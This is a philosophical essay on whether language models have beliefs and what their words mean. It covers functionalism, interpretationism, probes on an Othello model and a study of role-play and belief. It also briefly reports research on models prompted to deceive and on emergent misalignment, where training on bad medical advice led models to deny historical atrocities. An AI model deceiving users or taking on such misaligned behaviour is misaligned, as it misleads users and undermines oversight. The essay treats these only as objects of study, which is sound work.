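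To make this easier to accept, Helton argues that a state can lead to sincere assertions, guide action and serve as a premise in many kinds of inference without being a belief. Her example comes from a novel in which a teenager, Carolyn, has an elaborate fantasy that her uncle is a vampire. Carolyn asserts this sincerely and organises her life around it, but underneath she believes that he molests her, and the fantasy helps her to cope. However, the reason to doubt that Carolyn believes her uncle is a vampire is partly that she has a conflicting belief which explains the fantasy. Sheryl has no such conflicting belief about the market. Her case therefore depends on Helton's main argument, and someone who is sure that Sheryl's state is a belief could reasonably reject one of that argument's premises.

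### Profiles and laws

A theorist who identifies beliefs by their functional role has no special reason to deny that Sheryl is a believer. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, holds that to believe something is to match a stereotype of dispositions closely enough for the purpose at hand. Joe believes there is beer in his fridge if he is disposed to say so, to go to the fridge when he wants a beer, to feel surprised if he finds none, to conclude that there is something in the fridge, and so on. No single disposition is necessary. The stereotype would presumably also include a disposition to give up the belief on seeing an empty fridge. Sheryl lacks the corresponding disposition but matches most of the rest of her stereotype.

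Schwitzgebel allows for failures much as Flores does. If Joe is stingy and hides his beer from a guest, we excuse the departure from the stereotype because it occurs only in a narrow range of circumstances. But Schwitzgebel gives no disposition the special status that Flores gives to the capacity to respond to evidence. He thinks that once we know everything Sheryl is disposed to do, think and feel, there is no further question about what she really believes.

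Schwitzgebel also disagrees with Flores about what the concept of belief is for. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2017), he argues that belief should require action as well as intellectual endorsement, because defining it this way directs our attention to what matters. On this view, someone who sincerely agrees that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid, but treats them with contempt, does not fully believe it. Flores cares more about whether anyone could reason with this person. Both interests are legitimate, so the purpose of the concept may not decide between the two accounts.

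Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), in *Against dispositionalism*, think that Schwitzgebel's account is too superficial. On their view, a belief is a relation to a mental representation with a sentence-like structure. The laws that psychologists discover about how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine which relation it is. This is psychofunctionalism, which differs from versions of functionalism that take the role of belief from common sense.

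According to the laws Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose, evidence against a belief causes discomfort, called dissonance, and people relieve it in whatever way is easiest, which is often not the most rational. They avoid information that reflects badly on what they believe, and someone deeply committed to a cult may become more convinced when its failings come to light. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat this resistance as part of how belief works, whereas Flores would treat it as interference.

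In their main example, from 1959, participants spent a long time turning knobs for no purpose, then received either $1 or $20 for telling the next person that it was fun. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable. Supposedly they had no good excuse for lying, so they came to believe that they had not lied. But other labs have struggled to reproduce this kind of result. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes an attempt involving 39 labs in 19 countries and nearly 4,900 participants. In *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers 2024), the replicators call it a failed replication but agree that it does not disprove the theory of dissonance. Psychofunctionalists have to accept the risk that a proposed law, and with it that part of their account of belief, will turn out to be false.

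Other experiments have found resistance to evidence independently of that one. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) ran two experiments with a total of 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. The experimenters told each participant who did an unfamiliar discrimination task that she had succeeded or failed, then explained thoroughly that they had chosen this feedback at random beforehand. In the second experiment, observers watched the task and overheard the explanation. Both the participants and the observers persisted substantially in their first impressions of the participant's ability.

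The observers had much less at stake than the participants, so wounded pride or a wish to feel clever probably doesn't fully explain their results. They may have thought of other reasons why the participant would be good or bad at the task, and kept those reasons after the original one was discredited. If so, their beliefs were partly responding to evidence, though to poor evidence. The experiment shows that people often fail to revise discredited beliefs, but not that they lack the capacity to do so, so it is compatible with the Constraint.

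Flores proposes a layered model in which people update rationally unless motives, emotions or circumstances interfere. If perseverance appears even when people have little reason to resist, this model is harder to defend, because the psychofunctionalist can answer that there is no rational layer underneath, only the various ways in which beliefs change. To support the model, Flores needs cases in which removing a specific influence makes people update properly.

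However, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the laws of resistance presuppose some sensitivity to evidence. Dissonance arises only if the mind registers that some information counts against a belief, and people can avoid unwelcome evidence only if they can tell roughly which evidence is unwelcome. The dispute is over whether belief also requires a capacity to use that sensitivity rationally.

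### After the evidence, or because of it

A functional role includes what causes a state to change, so the capacity to respond to reasons may simply be part of a functional role, depending on what we mean by responding to evidence.

Two hypothetical programs assess photographs of rashes. Program A has a model of how lighting affects the colours in a photograph. When it is told that the only lamp in the room was red, it calculates that pale skin would have looked red too, and withdraws its claim that the rash is red. Program B has a list of phrases that engineers compiled from A's records, including "the only lamp was red", and it withdraws the claim whenever a message contains one of them. A and B give the same answer to every message in the records.

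Evidence against the claim causes both programs to withdraw it, but only A does so because of how the lamp bears on the colour of the skin. B would have reacted in the same way to "the patient owns a cat" if someone had put that on its list by mistake. New evidence would probably reveal the difference. A might be able to use the patient's report that she had just spilled beetroot juice on her arm if it also has a model of stains, but B can do nothing with the report unless the phrase is on its list.

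A theorist who describes functional roles only by inputs and outputs, and only for the messages in the records, has to treat the programs alike, while one who includes the states in between can tell them apart. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, describes this as a contrast between superficial accounts, which identify belief with surface patterns, and deep accounts, which identify it with whatever causes those patterns. Inner differences often show on the surface eventually. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment in which people who had to pick out spades and clubs from playing cards were much faster and more accurate than people who had to pick out cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. Ned Block's machine that looks up every possible reply is the extreme case, in which the inner difference would never show on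 the surface.

The capacity is a functional role if we describe roles finely enough, but we can't identify the right role just by listing what usually happens to a state. A complete list for human beliefs would include both updating on a thermometer reading and clinging to a first impression. To count the first as an exercise of the capacity and the second as a failure, we need to know what the evidence supports, which is a fact about evidence and propositions, not about what the thinker tends to do. In this sense, the capacity goes beyond functional role as Schwitzgebel and the psychofunctionalists use the term.

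Flores would add that the capacity has the function of responding to evidence, roughly as a heart has the function of pumping blood. But function alone does not distinguish A from B. The engineers gave B its list so that it would withdraw claims for good reasons, and a caterpillar's turning mechanism presumably has the function of getting it to food. In both cases, the evidence helps explain why the mechanism exists, but not what the mechanism does when it operates.

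A also does not have to think that the lamp is a reason for doubt, since Flores allows rational updating to happen outside awareness. The requirement seems to be that A's process follows what the evidence supports across a wide range of evidence, including kinds it has not met before. This capacity is plausibly a matter of degree. Flores holds that there is always a definite fact about whether an attitude meets the Constraint, even when we cannot tell. That is harder to accept if the capacity can be broader or narrower without any obvious cut-off.

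### Which evidence for which belief

The Constraint is a claim about attitude, but it also has consequences for content, because what evidence should change a belief depends on what the belief is about. Suppose a patient sends a photograph of a rash with the message "it's red". A reader might come to believe that the rash is red, or only that the patient called it red.

| New evidence | Belief that the rash is red | Belief that the patient called it red |
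|---|---|---|
| The only lamp in the room was red | Support weakens | Little changes |
| The patient's brother wrote the message | Little changes | Support collapses |
| A doctor examines the arm in daylight and finds it brown | Support collapses | Little changes |

If the reader's state disappears when she learns about the brother but survives the doctor's examination, and nothing is masking her capacity to respond, then that state is not the belief that the rash is red. Being able to update a belief that *p* means being able to respond to evidence about *p* in particular, so a state that responds only to evidence about something else cannot be the belief that *p*.

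Evidence can be a reason to revise one belief but not another, even when both are about the same thing. If someone has no idea that Eric Blair is George Orwell, a letter proving that Blair was abroad in a certain month gives them a reason to revise their beliefs about Blair, but not yet their beliefs about Orwell. Field's definition distinguishes sentences in a similar way, but it is about how a thinker's confidence actually varies, whereas the Constraint is about how a belief ought to change.

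This limits the possible contents of a state but doesn't determine which one it has. What a piece of evidence supports also depends on the thinker's other beliefs, since the lamp is irrelevant if the patient took the photograph outdoors. Moore (2021), in *Belief and Cognitive Science*, asks whether a child and a physicist who both believe that the moon's gravity causes the tides have the same belief. A much wider range of evidence could change the physicist's mind. If everything that would change a belief helped to fix its content, the two would believe different things, and the problem of holism would return. If only the evidence that ought to change a belief counts, they can share one. But we then need the belief's content to decide which evidence counts, so we can't also use that evidence to explain where the content comes from.

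Putnam's two planets are another case in which responsiveness to reasons may not settle what a belief is about. The same observations would lead people on both planets to revise their beliefs in the same way, but most philosophers think the beliefs are about different liquids. Schwitzgebel is less sure. He imagines water engineers from the two planets who swap places without knowing it, and points out that their colleagues could reasonably treat their opinions about water treatment as the same.

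Swapping "red" and "green" causes a related difficulty for a thinker whose evidence comes only in sentences. Evidence about a red lamp ought to weaken her confidence that pale-looking skin is really red, and evidence about a green lamp ought to do the same for green. But if we swap the colours when interpreting both her evidence and her beliefs, every rational change of mind remains rational, so a capacity to respond to reasons does not by itself connect her beliefs to redness. It would help if some of her evidence were the look of the rash itself, because her beliefs would then respond to evidence partly through her recognising redness.

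## Whether a model's outputs are enough to show what it believes

The nurse who thinks the clinic's assistant believes the rash is red has only its messages as evidence. More messages would help, since she could ask what follows from the claim or mention the red lamp. Some philosophers think that knowing everything the assistant would write in every possible conversation would settle what it believes, because having a belief is just being disposed to behave in the right ways. Others think two systems could write exactly the same things even if only one had beliefs.

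### Interpreting from the outside

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the best-known defenders of the first view. Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows nothing about a speaker's language or opinions and must work out both from the speaker's behaviour. She has to assume that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, because otherwise almost any sentence could mean almost anything. Dennett's interpreter predicts what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and assuming it will act accordingly. Dennett held that if this strategy works well enough, the system has those beliefs and desires.

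David Lewis allowed his interpreter much more evidence than Davidson did. As Chalmers recounts, Lewis wanted to work out the beliefs of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him, including those about his brain. Nobody knows all this about a person, but engineers can record every weight and activation in a language model. A follower of Lewis could use those records, but Davidson's interpreter could not.

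Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply interpretationism to language models. On their version, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation lets people easily derive accurate predictions in many different circumstances. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground predicts nothing new, since we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants something. If a man buys coffee because he wants some, we can predict that he will not want more after several cups and may want it again tomorrow. Atomic physics would predict his behaviour more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation.

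Attributing beliefs to a language model seems to help explain and predict its outputs. After reading that Lu is a professor of French history, a model might write that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. Engineers could in principle derive these sentences from the model's weights, but it is far easier to explain them by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor of French history and has ordinary beliefs about such professors. Even a false detail can fit this explanation. If the model adds, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if the model gave wildly inconsistent answers about everything, attributing these beliefs to it would help us predict very little, and an interpretationist would have to stop doing so.

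### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, groups Davidson's and Dennett's views with his own as forms of superficialism, because all three identify belief with surface patterns. On the purely behavioural forms, a block of balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always acted and reacted exactly like a person who believes this. Schwitzgebel's own form also counts conscious experience as part of the surface, so a system that felt nothing could be at most a borderline believer.

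This makes the nurse's question hard to answer, because Schwitzgebel expects no agreement soon on whether AI systems are conscious. He therefore proposes a further notion, belief\*, which leaves out the conscious part. A language model might believe\* that P if:

- it consistently outputs P, or something to the same effect, when someone asks about P directly;
- it often does so when P is relevant to something else it is writing;
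- it rarely denies P, denies what plainly follows from P, or claims not to know;
- when P and its other beliefs\* plainly imply something that matters to its answer, it commonly writes that too, or enters a state that makes it easier to write later;
- all this is fairly stable unless new evidence against P appears.

These conditions mainly concern attitude. They refer to text with the content of P, so we can apply them only if we already know what the model's words mean. An assistant might meet all five for "the rash is red" and we still might not know whether the belief\* is about redness or about whatever English speakers call "red".

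In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models did not generally meet the conditions. ChatGPT 4.5 was inconsistent about whether it preferred waffles or eggs. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, gave iron two different atomic numbers, and finally answered cobalt. He thought models did much better with common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. He also noted that the situation was changing fast, so his verdict is weak evidence about later models.

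Schwitzgebel expects people to find belief\* too useful to do without. Suppose a robot left a patient's pills in a drawer yesterday and somebody has since moved them. If the robot goes to that drawer, finds it empty and asks who took the pills, people will naturally say the robot believed they were there. He predicts that people will forget the asterisk and that "belief" will eventually change its meaning.

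Chalmers uses a similar notion in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes *p*. He leaves open whether a quasi-belief is a real belief. An interpretationist can say it is, while someone who thinks belief requires consciousness can say it isn't and still use quasi-beliefs to predict what the assistant will write. Both notions allow people who disagree about interpretationism to describe models in the same way, but neither gives anyone a new reason to accept it.

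### Marion Starlight

Interpretationists have a stronger case if beliefs explain something that a more modest hypothesis cannot. The main rival hypothesis, which the psychologist Alison Gopnik developed, compares a language model to a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written without believing any of it. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him because the biography's author was writing about him, even if the page blew into the copier.

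Language models also write sentences that nobody has written before, but Lederman and Mahowald think the comparison can still hold. A model gets its words from human texts, and it combines them intelligibly because those texts were intelligible. A model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. The new sentences could therefore get their meaning from the human texts.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and describe their life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If nobody had used it for him before, the model can't have copied its reference from an earlier use. Lederman and Mahowald think that models can also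 draw a picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts and describe it using those names. These names refer to things that did not exist until the model drew them.

On a standard theory, a new name refers to something because the person who introduces it intends it to. When a model introduces the name, this is easy to explain if the model had such an intention. Otherwise, the intention must be someone else's, and Lederman and Mahowald consider several candidates. One is the people who rated the model's answers during post-training, but models without that training could probably introduce new names well enough. Another is the engineers, who may have intended the model's words to be meaningful. But if the words depended on that intention for their meaning, a copy that other engineers built only to measure how probable sentences are would produce meaningless text. The user who wrote the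 prompt may also have had an intention, but a random process could have generated the same prompt.

Readers are the most promising candidates for giving a model's text its meaning, since they can learn something from it, but people can learn from a signal that doesn't mean what their own words mean. If a frog evolved to croak something like "rain" before every wet day, English speakers could learn about the weather from it, yet the croak would not mean what our word means.

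The argument depends on the judgment that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the view that most of a model's text is meaningful but its new names are not. They claim only to have found some evidence of attitudes. An opponent could also say that the name is short for the description around it, and that the words in that description all have inherited meanings. Lederman and Mahowald could reply that a description gives a name its reference only if someone intends it to.

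Even if the model had an intention, it is unclear whether the intention was to refer to Robespierre or to whatever "Robespierre" refers to. The outputs might be the same in either case, as with the two possible beliefs about the colour of the rash.

### Representing and acting

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a system needs two things to have beliefs and desires: internal states that represent the world, and stable dispositions to act. They think language models meet the first condition on the main theories of representation, because the models' internal states carry information about the world and affect what the models write. They are less sure about the second. A chatbot would meet it only if the best explanation of its outputs were that it pursues goals, and its outputs may not be stable enough for that. Chatbots' behaviour in games suggests that they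 can plan, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not think the evidence is decisive.

Representation and dispositions to behave can each occur without the other. A street map represents where the hospital is but has no disposition to go there. A machine might behave like a thinker without representing anything in the way a thinker does.

In 1981, Block imagined a lookup machine in which programmers had stored every sensible typed conversation up to an hour long. Whenever the user types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. It could answer as well as an intelligent person, but it only matches strings of characters. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and therefore that behaviour is not enough for thought.

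The machine is possible in principle because there are only finitely many conversations of a given length. With 30 characters on the keyboard, the number of strings of a thousand characters is

30¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴⁷⁷.

Block imagined a machine that converses for an hour by looking up its replies in a stored list of every sensible conversation of that length. Most strings of that length are nonsense, but even a tiny fraction of them would be far too many to store in the observable universe, which contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything that can actually talk sensibly for an hour about whatever we choose must therefore work in some other way. This answers Block if we want to know whether behaviour is good evidence of belief, but not if we want to know what belief is, since that question also concerns machines nobody could build.

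Lederman and Mahowald discuss ELIZA, an early chat program. Someone who talked to it for an hour might think it had beliefs, but treating it as a lookup table explains its behaviour better, including its mistakes. This reply does not work for Block's machine, which makes no such mistakes and is much easier to predict by attributing beliefs to it than by reading its table. An interpretationist who uses Lederman and Mahowald's definition therefore seems to have to count the machine as a believer or add a requirement about its internal workings. Schwitzgebel could say that the machine has beliefs\* but that, if it has no experiences, it is at best a borderline case of real belief.

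Language models do not work like Block's machine. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Othello has four possible opening moves, and in one experiment the researchers left every game that began with one of them out of the training data. The model played the omitted games as well as it played the others, so it can't simply have looked them up. But we can conclude this only because we also know how the model was trained, since the moves alone could also have come from a table of games.

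### Shanahan's warning

Murray Shanahan thinks belief is the wrong notion for a language model on its own. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he considers a model that is given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and continues with "Neil Armstrong". On his account, we are really asking which words are likely to follow in text of the kind the model learned from, and the model can answer that without knowing anything about the Moon. He does not object to loose talk of belief as a convenience, as when we say that a satnav thinks we are in the river. But he worries that people will take it literally when a system converses as fluently as a person.

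If this argument relied only on the model's training to predict words, it would be an instance of the redescription fallacy. Shanahan's better reason for his conclusion is that a thinker can believe something about the world we share only if it can check that belief against the world and change its mind. A model that only continues text can check its sentences only against more text.

That reason is much weaker for a model inside a larger system, as Shanahan recognises. A model that can use a search engine can consult sources outside its weights. If it takes images as input, what it writes can depend on what is in front of a camera, and in a robot it can also move to get a better view. So it is more appropriate to attribute beliefs to an assistant that can open the patient's photograph and ask for another one in daylight than to a text-only model that can only repeat what the patient says.

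### Who holds the belief?

What a model writes also depends heavily on the preceding text. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes an experiment in which Geng and colleagues asked models about moral and political questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and observed what they chose to do. After the models argued about the question or read related documents, both their stated opinions and their choices had shifted significantly. Role-play can have even larger effects. A model playing Aristotle may write that the Sun goes round the Earth, while the same model denies this to an astronomy student in another conversation.

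If the model is the believer, these two conversations seem to show that it contradicts itself or has no opinion. Chalmers replies that the believer is instead the thing the user talks to, which exists at the level of the conversation. Very roughly, it is a series of runs of the model, possibly on different computers, connected by the text of the conversation so far. A popular model takes part in thousands of conversations at once, and on this view each has its own agent. The agents in these two conversations can therefore disagree about astronomy as two people can.

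This proposal fits the case of the clinic's assistant, because if anything has evidence about this patient's rash, it is the agent in this conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise treat questions about representation as mainly about the language model, and questions about action as mainly about the chatbot that engineers build from it.

The proposal also implies that if a researcher asks the same question in 100 new conversations and gets 60 yeses and 40 noes, she has not shown that any single agent keeps changing its mind. But the proposal's defenders cannot posit a new agent after every inconsistent answer, or nothing would count against the claim that a system has beliefs. Within a conversation, they must at least count it as the same agent when the subject changes and when someone challenges something it wrote earlier.

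Even within one conversation, role-play can obscure what a model believes. The agent in the first window might have Aristotle's beliefs about the Sun, or it might be an assistant pretending to have them, and a few paragraphs in Aristotle's voice would not show which. Chalmers distinguishes between a system that merely plays a character and one that has realised it. An assistant that behaves helpfully however we test it may have realised that character rather than be playing it, since there may be no other character behind the role.

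Researchers who study deception have the same difficulty. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out that experimenters often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional scenario. This makes it unclear whether the model is trying to mislead anyone or just following an instruction to play a deceiver. Some prompts also seem to change what a model believes, so when it contradicts something it wrote elsewhere, it may be honest both times. Smith and colleagues think deciding between these possibilities is difficult at best, and that for current models there may be no definite answer.

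### What a state carries and what it does

Researchers might avoid some of these difficulties by looking inside the model, but then they need to know when an internal state represents something. Chalmers finds two main principles in philosophical theories of representation. The first is that a state represents what it carries information about. If part of a network becomes active whenever a picture contains a cat, it may represent cats. The second is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. If strengthening the same activity makes the system write about cats, that is also evidence that the activity represents cats. The information principle seems to work better for perception and the use principle for abstract concepts such as addition, although the way a system uses a state often fits several interpretations. Many theories therefore appeal to both principles.

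The information a state carries may not be enough to determine what it represents. If patients usually describe their skin accurately, a state in the assistant that becomes active when a patient types "red" carries information about both the patient's words and their skin. Its correlations in ordinary cases won't show which of these it represents, but how the assistant uses it might help. If the state affects which disease the assistant suggests, it works more like a belief about the skin than it would if it affected only summaries of what the patient wrote.

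Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) proposed four standards for deciding whether an internal state is a belief. Friedman and Duede restate them as follows:

- Accuracy: such states should be true where we would expect the system to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: they should fit together. A model that represents "the rash is red" as true should represent "the rash is not red" as false.
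- Uniformity: the system should represent truth in the same way in different domains, such as medicine and geography.
- Use: the states should help to produce what the system writes.

A single false belief can meet these standards, because they require accuracy of the system's beliefs as a group. The standards are also mostly about attitude, so meeting them could show that a model treats a sentence as true without showing what the sentence means to it.

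### Probes and an altered Othello board

To find such states, researchers usually train a probe, which is a small separate program that takes a model's activations as its input. For example, they might give the model hundreds of true and false sentences and record the activations in one layer each time, as a list of numbers *h*. The probe never receives the sentences themselves. A common kind of probe estimates the probability that a sentence is true by

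P(true | *h*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)).

The researchers adjust the numbers in *w* and *b* until the probe labels their examples correctly. The vector *w* is a direction in the space of the model's possible activations, and the probe measures how far *h* lies in that direction. If the probe also labels new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about truth, or about something that correlates with it.

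Probes meant to detect truth can instead detect something that correlates with it. Levinstein and Herrmann tested a type of probe that other researchers had trained on affirmative sentences, and it failed on negated ones, so it had not found truth in general. According to Friedman and Duede, later work on larger models by Marks and Tegmark found a truth direction that carried over from one set of sentences to another. Bürger and colleagues then argued that models need two directions, one of which depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative.

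A successful probe might also find information that the model never uses. Li and colleagues trained their Othello model on moves such as "F5 D6 C3" without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and it learned to produce mostly legal moves. Probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that the activations might have recorded only the list of moves. The probe could then have learned the rules of Othello in its own training and used them to compute the board from that list.

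To test this, the researchers took activations that a probe classified as a black piece on a certain square and changed them so that the probe would classify them as a white piece there. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, including some that were illegal on the real one. This is good evidence that the model keeps track of the board using the states that the probes found.

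Interventions are weaker evidence about which concepts a model uses to represent the board than about whether it represents the board at all. Friedman and Duede point out that researchers get very different results if they label squares by whether the piece belongs to the player about to move, instead of by colour. A black piece belongs to that player on one turn and to the opponent on the next, so anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other. An intervention can therefore change how the model treats a square without showing whether the model represents the piece as black or as its own.

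### Do models believe the parts they play?

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) combined probes with tests of behaviour. They had two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B, play ten historical people and five typical members of past societies. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that a luminiferous aether carries light. They compared these with false statements that the character would have rejected, on the same topics. Since both groups are false, a probe that detected only truth and falsehood should treat them alike unless the character made a difference.

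The researchers created the characters in several ways. They gave some models only a prompt describing the character, or up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life. They fine-tuned others, training them further on 300 answers in the character's voice. The deepest method, character training, starts from a written account of the character's outlook, trains the model to prefer answers that fit this account, and then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself.

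For comparison, they also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in many other areas. Here the examples contained bad medical advice, and the tests included statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed people who committed them.

The probes learned from 800 true and 800 false statements. To compare models, the researchers rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1:

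rescaled score = (score − average for false) / (average for true − average for false).

They also tested behaviour. In one test, they put a false statement into the model's own turn and then wrote, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another language model judged whether the tested model defended the statement. In another test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the false statement and checked whether the model reasoned from that statement. The main results for Llama were as follows.

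| Training | Rise in probe score for false statements | Defended the false statement | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the character's answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned models answered questions about their name, birthplace and similar facts in character 98.4% of the time. Yet they seldom defended the character's mistaken claims when challenged, often withdrawing them while staying in character, and their probe scores for those claims hardly rose. They did defend 64.9% of the statements that were both true and acceptable to the character, so they were not giving in to every challenge.

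Playing a character still made some difference. The fine-tuned models defended only 0.5% of the falsehoods the character would have rejected, compared with 14.2% of those it would have believed. Character training had a larger effect. After it, Llama denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often, and its probe scores for those truths fell.

For ordinary role-play, the probes and the behavioural tests both indicate that the model does not believe what its character believes. An interpretationist can accept this conclusion without looking inside the model, because the character's lines are only part of the model's behaviour, and its answers to challenges and further questions fit the hypothesis that it is pretending. The study is therefore evidence against inferring belief from a few sentences, but not against Dennett's view.

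Character training and emergent misalignment are harder for an interpretationist to explain, because they led to similar behaviour but different probe scores. If the probes measure belief, some difference in belief between the two kinds of model did not show in the models' behaviour on these tests. But the false statements were about different subjects in the two cases, so the comparison is only rough.

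The probes may also measure something other than belief. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand and accept that their probes might track how likely or coherent a statement is. Some of their results support this. After fine-tuning, the falsehoods that the characters would have believed averaged 0.43 on the scale from false to true, but they had already averaged about 0.38 before it. Old scientific mistakes are often plausible, and the probe may have responded partly to that.

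A statement's probe score weakly predicted whether the fine-tuned model would defend it. Models defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above it. Comparing the probe with behaviour therefore gives some reason to take the probe seriously.

### Why probes need behaviour

Friedman and Duede argue that such comparisons are unavoidable. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Accepting something means treating it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. A nurse may treat every used needle as infected even though she believes most are not. The things she accepts can fit together well and affect her behaviour in many areas, so they could meet much of what Herrmann and Levinstein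 require of a belief.

We can tell belief from acceptance by varying the circumstances, because acceptance changes with what is at stake, while belief should change with the evidence. If a mistake would do no harm, the nurse might stop treating the needles as infected, even though she has learned nothing new about them. Similarly, the assistant might write "this rash is infected" only because missing an infection is dangerous. A probe trained on true and false sentences can't distinguish this from a belief unless researchers also vary the stakes and the evidence. They would have to decide which variations matter by considering how believers behave.

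Friedman and Duede draw a parallel with neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that researchers need to study behaviour before they can understand neural circuits. Some fish find objects in the dark by producing a weak electric field. Researchers first studied how these fish process electrical signals by stimulating the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that whole-body signals mostly resemble communication from other fish, while prey affect a much smaller area. Applying signals to smaller areas revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

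The argument is convincing against relying on probes alone, but it does not show that behaviour is enough. With the fish, researchers used observation to decide where to look, but they still had to look inside to find the mechanism. Friedman and Duede accept that internal mechanisms are worth studying, but they mainly want to know whether people can predict, steer and trust language models. They think that researchers can often set aside the question of whether a model has beliefs at all for those purposes. The nurse can't set that question aside if she wants to know whether the assistant believes that the rash is red or is only writing as if it believed that.

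They recommend severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. They warn that even then, findings from one kind of conversation may not hold in another. A probe that identifies the true sentences in a list about geography might fail when a worried patient asks about a photograph. Before anyone relied on it in the clinic, researchers would need to test it on such conversations, including some in which the patient is wrong about the colour.

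## Whether language models draw the inferences a content requires

Even a reliable probe for truth would not show what "the rash is red" means to the clinic's assistant. If inferential role fixes content, we can look at what the assistant infers from the sentence and what it takes the sentence to rule out. Some philosophers think models already do enough of this for their words to have content. Others think nothing a model writes could count as an inference in the required sense, however closely it matches what a competent speaker would write.

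### Meaning as relations among concepts

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text is about. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that meaning lies in relations among concepts, and that language models capture many of these relations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject this reply in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025). They describe it as the idea that a model encodes how tokens relate to each other and can recover information about meaning from those relations, without separate access to the things the words stand for. On this view, the assistant would have the concept RED, or something close to it, if its states for "red" stood in the right relations to its states for "coloured", "scarlet", "green" and "blood".

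The reply is most plausible for words like "and" and "not", which don't seem to stand for anything. For "red", a text-only model would have the whole concept only if hyper-inferentialism is true. Someone who holds Block's two-factor theory could accept a weaker version, on which the model has the internal part of the meaning but lacks the relation to red things.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, turn instead to Brandom's inferentialism. Distributional semantics, the usual account of what models learn, holds that a word's meaning is the range of contexts it appears in. Arai and Tsugawa think this explains too little about how models behave. They also reject theories that explain meaning by truth conditions, because truth for a model is relative to its training data, so these theories would make its output meaningless. They find that result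 counterintuitive, but this will not persuade anyone who already thinks the output is meaningless.

Their better reason is that Brandom explains the contents of minds by the norms of public language, so his followers can leave open whether models have intentions. Anyone who starts from speakers' intentions has to settle that question. But Brandom can do without intentions only because he relies on commitments, and it is no easier to say whether a model has commitments.

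### No intentions, no meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "a bat is stuck in the window". Everybody else can see that it is a cricket bat and would naturally take her to mean that, which would make her statement true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, so what she intended matters more than the most reasonable interpretation of her words.

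Hattiangadi and Schoubye find the same dependence in words that are not ambiguous. When Sita says that a 130 cm boy is quite tall, she is right if she means tall for a five-year-old and wrong if she means tall for a human being. "Red" seems similar, since the color of red hair would not count as red in paint. More generally, any string of marks could belong to endlessly many possible languages, and they think a speaker's attitudes have to determine which one.

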